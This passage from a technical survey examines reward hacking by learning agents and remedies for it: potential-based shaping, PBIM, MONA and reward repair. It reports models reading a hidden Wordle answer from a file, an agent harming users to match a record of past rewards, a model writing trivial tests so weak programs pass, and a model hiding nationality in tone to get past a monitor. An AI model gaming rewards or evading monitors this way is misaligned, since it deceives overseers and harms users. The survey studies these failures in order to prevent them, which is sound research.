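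Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could detect every use of one. In their memory experiment, language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with earlier games still in context. The shortcut was to read the secret word from a file in a simulated file system. Three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) completed 20 runs each, and two others never used the shortcut in this setting.

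The models often played several games before first opening the file. After opening it once, they almost always did so again. In one run, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that a decrypted file had worked in the previous game, and it considered the same approach for the new one.

Memory could plausibly cause this by making the shortcut easier. In another of Roth and colleagues' Wordle tests, models read the solution less often when it was better hidden, and an agent that remembers where the file is no longer has to search. But they didn't repeat the ten-game runs with the memory erased between games, so they don't know how often the same models would have cheated without it. Games after the first cheat also come later in a run, when the agent has seen more losses and more of the file system. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows how exploitation persists within a context but not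 what a learner with memory would come to do under reward.

Memory can also contain scores. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested seven language models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a hand-written record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose an action that fitted the record of past success but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, calls this memory-induced reward hacking.

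The models' weights didn't change, so the record alone steered them towards what had scored well. Because people wrote the records, the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a misleading memory by itself.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues did compare one model with and without memory. A coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these strategies in its context, but only 54.4 per cent with them. This shows an effect of memory more clearly, but the experiment measured refusals, not the pursuit of a score. It also lacked a control with an equal amount of neutral text, so some of the drop may come from the longer context.

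### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train a learner against the same learned judge that scores the history, with and without an explicit record of that history in its state, and measure the true return both times.

The closest test comes from work on exploration. The SOFE experiment with E3B compares agents with and without the record in their state, keeps the bonus the same, and measures success at the task. The bonus depends on a trained network, as a learned judge's reward does, but it measures novelty rather than the quality of the agent's work, and the agents needed to explore to reach the goal. The experiment therefore tests whether a record helps when information is missing, not what happens when a judge rewards the wrong histories.

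*Remember to be Curious* (2026) separately varies the agent's memory and the memory of the model that sets a curiosity bonus. Agents with weaker memory explored less well. When the bonus model had no lasting memory of the scene, agents spun in place or got stuck against obstacles, probably because the model could reward the same view again after forgetting it. If so, the remedy is to improve the bonus model's memory rather than the agent's. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) removes a five-frame history from the learned reward model and leaves policy training unchanged.

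Early and colleagues trained some agents on a learned history-dependent reward and let them see the reward model's memory. Their agents without memory received the true reward, so comparing the two groups can't show what the memory did under the learned reward. Their simulated raters also had no biases to exploit.

Early and colleagues ask in a footnote whether an agent should maximise the biased rating if a reward model has captured a human bias such as the peak-end rule, but they leave the question to people with more relevant expertise. For example, an agent that planned holidays for star ratings, and could see the reward model's memory of the best day so far, might spend the budget on one spectacular day and a good last one.

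## Which changes to the reward or its optimisation remove the incentive?

A record of the past can enable an exploit as well as end one, so developers may have to change the reward itself or the way training optimises it. Minimum-form credit, format checks and fresh judge contexts each block one kind of exploit. More general remedies are to design bonuses that cancel out over an episode, train the learner to ignore later rewards, or correct the evaluator's errors. These general remedies have very different effects on the faulty coffee evaluator, which gives a reward of 1 for every arrival at the office after the first coffee.

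### Bonuses that cancel out

Developers often add a bonus to guide a learner whose main reward is rare, but the learner may pursue the bonus instead. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recall two classic cases in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rider that earned reward for moving towards its goal learned to ride in small circles, because there was no penalty for moving away.

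In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pays the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Moving away from the goal then costs about as much as moving towards it earned. From step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $N$, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{n=t}^{N-1}\gamma^{n-t}\big(\gamma\Phi_{n+1}-\Phi_n\big)=\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N-\Phi_t,$$

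because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The term $-\Phi_t$ can't affect the agent's choice at step $t$, since the agent is already in its current state, but $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N$ can, because the agent may influence where the episode ends. This second term shrinks to zero in an endless run with discounting and bounded potentials. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the final potential to zero.

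Suppose holding coffee has a potential of 2 and every other situation a potential of 0, and ignore discounting. An agent that delivers the coffee gains 2 for picking it up, loses 2 for handing it over and earns 1 for the task. An agent that holds the coffee until time runs out keeps the 2, so it does better by never delivering. With a final potential of zero, it has to give the 2 back and ends with nothing. (Prob-IRM's shaping term had a final potential that wasn't zero, which is why it doubled the reward for a false belief.)

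### Bonuses that depend on history

A bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares depends on earlier visits, so a potential that assigns one value to each square can't produce it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lets the potential depend on the whole history. It proves that adding the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged if the average of $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N-\Phi_t$ doesn't depend on the action at step $t$.

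Their method, PBIM, meets this condition without anyone having to work out the potential. It pays each bonus $F_n$ as usual until the last step, $N-1$, and then takes them all back:

$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n-(N-1)}F_n.$$

The negative powers of $\gamma$ offset discounting, so the bonuses and the repayment exactly cancel when valued from the start of the episode.

A bonus must not depend on later actions, or the agent could choose those actions to reduce how much of the bonus is later subtracted. A process reward model that reads only the text so far meets this requirement, but the judge in *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't, because it can use later steps to assess earlier ones.

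Forbes and colleagues tested the method in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counted visits to the current square in that episode, with separate counts for having and not having the key. With $\alpha=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.995$, an agent one step from the goal on its first visit to a square gains by waiting a step, because it loses 0.005 of the goal reward to discounting but earns 0.0125 for the second visit. With $\alpha=0.005$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it loses 0.01 by waiting and earns only 0.0025.

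The table shows how many training steps the agents needed, in millions, and how many moves they took per episode after training. The last row comes from the extended work, which also allows earlier repayment.

| Bonus | Training, small bonus | Moves, small bonus | Training, large bonus | Moves, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Plain | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
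| Repaid at the end | 2.29 | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid ten steps later | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |

The third row shows that a guarantee about the best policy does little to ensure that the agent learns it. All the bonuses were positive and one large penalty at the end offset them, so the agent could learn to treat the squares near the goal as bad. Centring subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which removes most of that false signal. Even with centring, the agent took about 51 moves in the large-bonus setting, where 38 were enough. Each row appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences between rows mean little.

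In a second test, agents had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards observations that a trained network predicts badly. Agents with the plain bonus never reached the goal because they kept exploring. Agents whose bonus was centred and later taken back did as well as agents without any bonus, averaged over ten runs.

The extended work proves that every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies is equivalent to adding some bonus and subtracting it exactly once, at the same step or later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this general form applies only to episodic tasks.

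The main problem is that the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. With $\gamma=0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and rare rewards, and the agents never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus after a single step avoided such large penalties, but the agents still scored less than agents with the plain RND bonus.

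An alternative, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best for the main reward. A version that phased in the adjustment during training scored higher than the unadjusted bonus, with 20 runs of each. But ADOPS relies on a critic's estimates of the main reward, so it could make the wrong adjustments if the critic lacks the relevant history.

### Improvement bonuses and the main reward

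The bonus $r_2-r_1$ for improving an answer looks like a difference of potentials, with each draft's score as its potential. But an episode with two attempts has three changes of potential (again without discounting):

| Event | Change in potential |
|---|---|
| First attempt | $r_1-0$ |
| Second attempt | $r_2-r_1$ |
| End of episode | $0-r_2$ |

The three terms sum to zero. An improvement bonus alone includes only the middle term, $r_2-r_1$, so a lower first score raises the total. Adding the missing reward for the first attempt gives $r_1+(r_2-r_1)=r_2$, which removes the incentive to fail first.

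That sum is Cho and colleagues' reward with their weight set to 1, the setting in which their model didn't learn to correct itself. Potential-based shaping can change when reward arrives, but it can't give a wrong answer followed by a right one more total reward than two right answers. A developer who wants to give extra reward for improvement has to give up the guarantee or, as Kumar and colleagues did, exclude the bonus from the first attempt's credit.

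A more serious objection is that the guarantee only preserves whichever policies are best under the main reward. If the faulty coffee evaluator supplies that reward, the best policy with or without shaping is to walk in and out of the office. Treating the evaluator's entire score as a bonus to be subtracted later doesn't help either, because every policy then gets a total reward of zero. Forbes and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with tasks whose main reward is precisely known.

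Shaping could still be useful where a judge only supplements a trusted reward. For example, a developer could reward a program for passing reliable tests, add a judge's step scores as bonuses, and subtract those bonuses later. Extra planning steps would then add nothing to the total reward. None of the experiments above used a judge's scores as the bonus, so we don't know how well a language model would learn from them.

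### Optimising one step at a time

Shaping lets the learner plan ahead and makes the bonuses cancel. Another approach stops training from rewarding an action for what it sets up later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit each action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects:

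$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big].$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval lets the agent learn actions whose benefits come only later, such as going to the coffee machine.

With the faulty coffee evaluator, stepping out of the office earns no immediate reward but lets the agent earn another one by coming back in. Ordinary training credits the step out with that later reward. MONA doesn't, so the agent has no incentive to leave unless the overseer approves of leaving.

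The overseer must therefore judge prospects by the intended standard. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best achievable future reward, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. But if the original reward comes from the faulty evaluator, an overseer who forecast it perfectly would strongly approve of stepping out of the office, and the exploit would return.

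### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested exploits that require at least two steps. In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score depended on how many of them it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a poor program could pass them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Each method had ten training runs.

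The second test concerned loans. The model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its decisions got much worse when Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications. With MONA, the switch made no difference, and the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

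One run accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the result hardly changed. The paper suggests that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a two-step exploit than of a monitor causing the model to hide the behaviour.

In the third test, Camera Dropbox, the agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole. The episode ended when a camera saw the block go in, so an agent could obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks in. A one-step learner with good approval pushed in a single block, as intended, while learners with longer horizons obstructed the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit.

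### Good plans and single bad steps

MONA prevents the agent from learning plans whose value the overseer can't foresee, whether or not they are good. Suppose an overseer estimates that a familiar action is worth 0.6 and an unfamiliar one 0.1, so an agent trained with MONA chooses the familiar one. If the unfamiliar action is really worth 0.9, the result is 0.3 worse. If the unfamiliar action is really worth nothing and would score highly only by fooling the judge, the result is 0.6 better. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the first case with AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts initially took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they expected developers to be able to find and fix.

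If approval is based on how the task turns out when another model finishes it, the exploit can return. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, and the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on its actual outcome.

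Training a model to give the approval is also difficult. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the best run with a learned overseer showed no reward hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, far less than with ideal approval. The lack of hacking in that run is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything is also unlikely to find an exploit.

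The strongest objection is that a short horizon does not remove the incentive to take a single step that scores too highly. In the programming test, the model could still have written a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. The redundant inspections by Zhao and colleagues' trailer-editing agent were probably exploits of this kind. MONA also leaves an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action is promising. It does not strictly rule out longer exploits either, because an agent may carry out the first part of an exploit for some other reason and then find the rest immediately rewarding.

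### Repairing the reward

If a faulty reward is mostly right, developers can keep it and learn a correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents such a method, PBRR. It adds a trained correction $g$ to the faulty reward $\hat r$:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=\hat r(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then collects whole trajectories from that policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A person compares trajectories from the two policies, and PBRR uses all comparisons so far to refit its correction to the reward.

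Many corrections could explain the same comparisons, so the training loss favours small, targeted ones:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked correctly}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory, and $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for fitting preferences. The second term discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. The third discourages raising the reward of the better trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.

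Suppose a person prefers a run in which the agent delivers coffee and stays in the office to one in which it walks in ten times and out nine times. The faulty evaluator gives these runs total rewards of 1 and 10. Lowering the reward for arrivals would also lower the better run's total, so minimising the loss favours a penalty $c$ for stepping out with the coffee bit set. Any $c$ above 1 brings the second run's total, $10-9c$, below 1 and removes the incentive to leave and re-enter.

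This correction works even though $g$ depends on only one step at a time. Correcting other errors requires a record of history. If the evaluator rewarded every arrival, with or without coffee, and the state included only the agent's square, an agent that skipped the coffee would earn 1. Cancelling that reward would also cancel it for an agent that had fetched the coffee. With the coffee bit in the state, the correction can cancel the reward only for arrivals without coffee. So a record of history can be necessary to repair the reward even where it wouldn't stop exploitation by itself.

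The experiments used four tasks with known exploits. In the simplest, an agent had to water tomatoes, but the faulty reward also paid it for visiting a sprinkler that only made them look watered. The others concerned traffic at a motorway junction, insulin for a simulated patient and lockdowns in a simulated pandemic. A program made all the comparisons from the true reward:

| Task | Comparisons per round | After two rounds |
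|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched a reward learned from scratch. The 361 comparisons came from pairing each of 19 trajectories from one policy with each of 19 from the other. Scoring each of the 38 trajectories once might take people much less effort, but they would have to score whole trajectories consistently.

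The tomato task also shows why it helps to start from a partly correct reward. The true reward gave credit for each tomato only on the agent's first visit. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch gave credit for every visit, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. The faulty reward that PBRR started from already handled first visits correctly, so PBRR mainly had to remove the credit for the sprinkler.

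PBRR didn't come close to the best performance on the tomato task when the starting reward was random. It also did worse when labels were so noisy that a comparison that would have had a 90 per cent chance of being labelled correctly had only a 75 per cent chance. In the insulin task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made performance worse, so the reward may still have contained errors that the earlier policies hadn't exposed.

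Its theoretical guarantee for the version in these experiments is also modest. If the labels are noiseless and several other assumptions hold, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. This guarantees little if the reference policy is poor, although in the experiments even a random one worked about as well. The faulty rewards were also hand-written formulas, so the results don't show how many comparisons it would take to repair a language-model judge.

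### What each remedy assumes about the judge

| Remedy | What developers must trust | What a faulty judge can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The main reward | Any exploit, if the judge supplies the main reward |
| MONA | Approval of each action before its outcome is known | Single steps that score too highly, and persuasion of the overseer |
| Reward repair | Comparisons of whole trajectories | Errors that the people comparing trajectories share or never see |

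In the CUDA example, the evaluator rated a silent log above a visible failure. If developers can test whether CUDA works and use the result as the main reward, adding potential-based bonuses for a clean log won't change the best policy.

MONA's short horizon doesn't help here, because installing CUDA with errors suppressed is a single action. Its approval reward could help if the overseer reads the command itself and disapproves of suppressing errors.

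Whether reward repair removes the incentive to hide failures depends on what the people making the comparisons can see. If they see only the logs, they will make the same mistake as the evaluator and prefer the hidden failure, so the correction will preserve the incentive. If they can also check whether the installation worked, the correction can be trained on their comparisons to penalise hidden failures, provided its input includes something that distinguishes these from runs where the agent just stopped.
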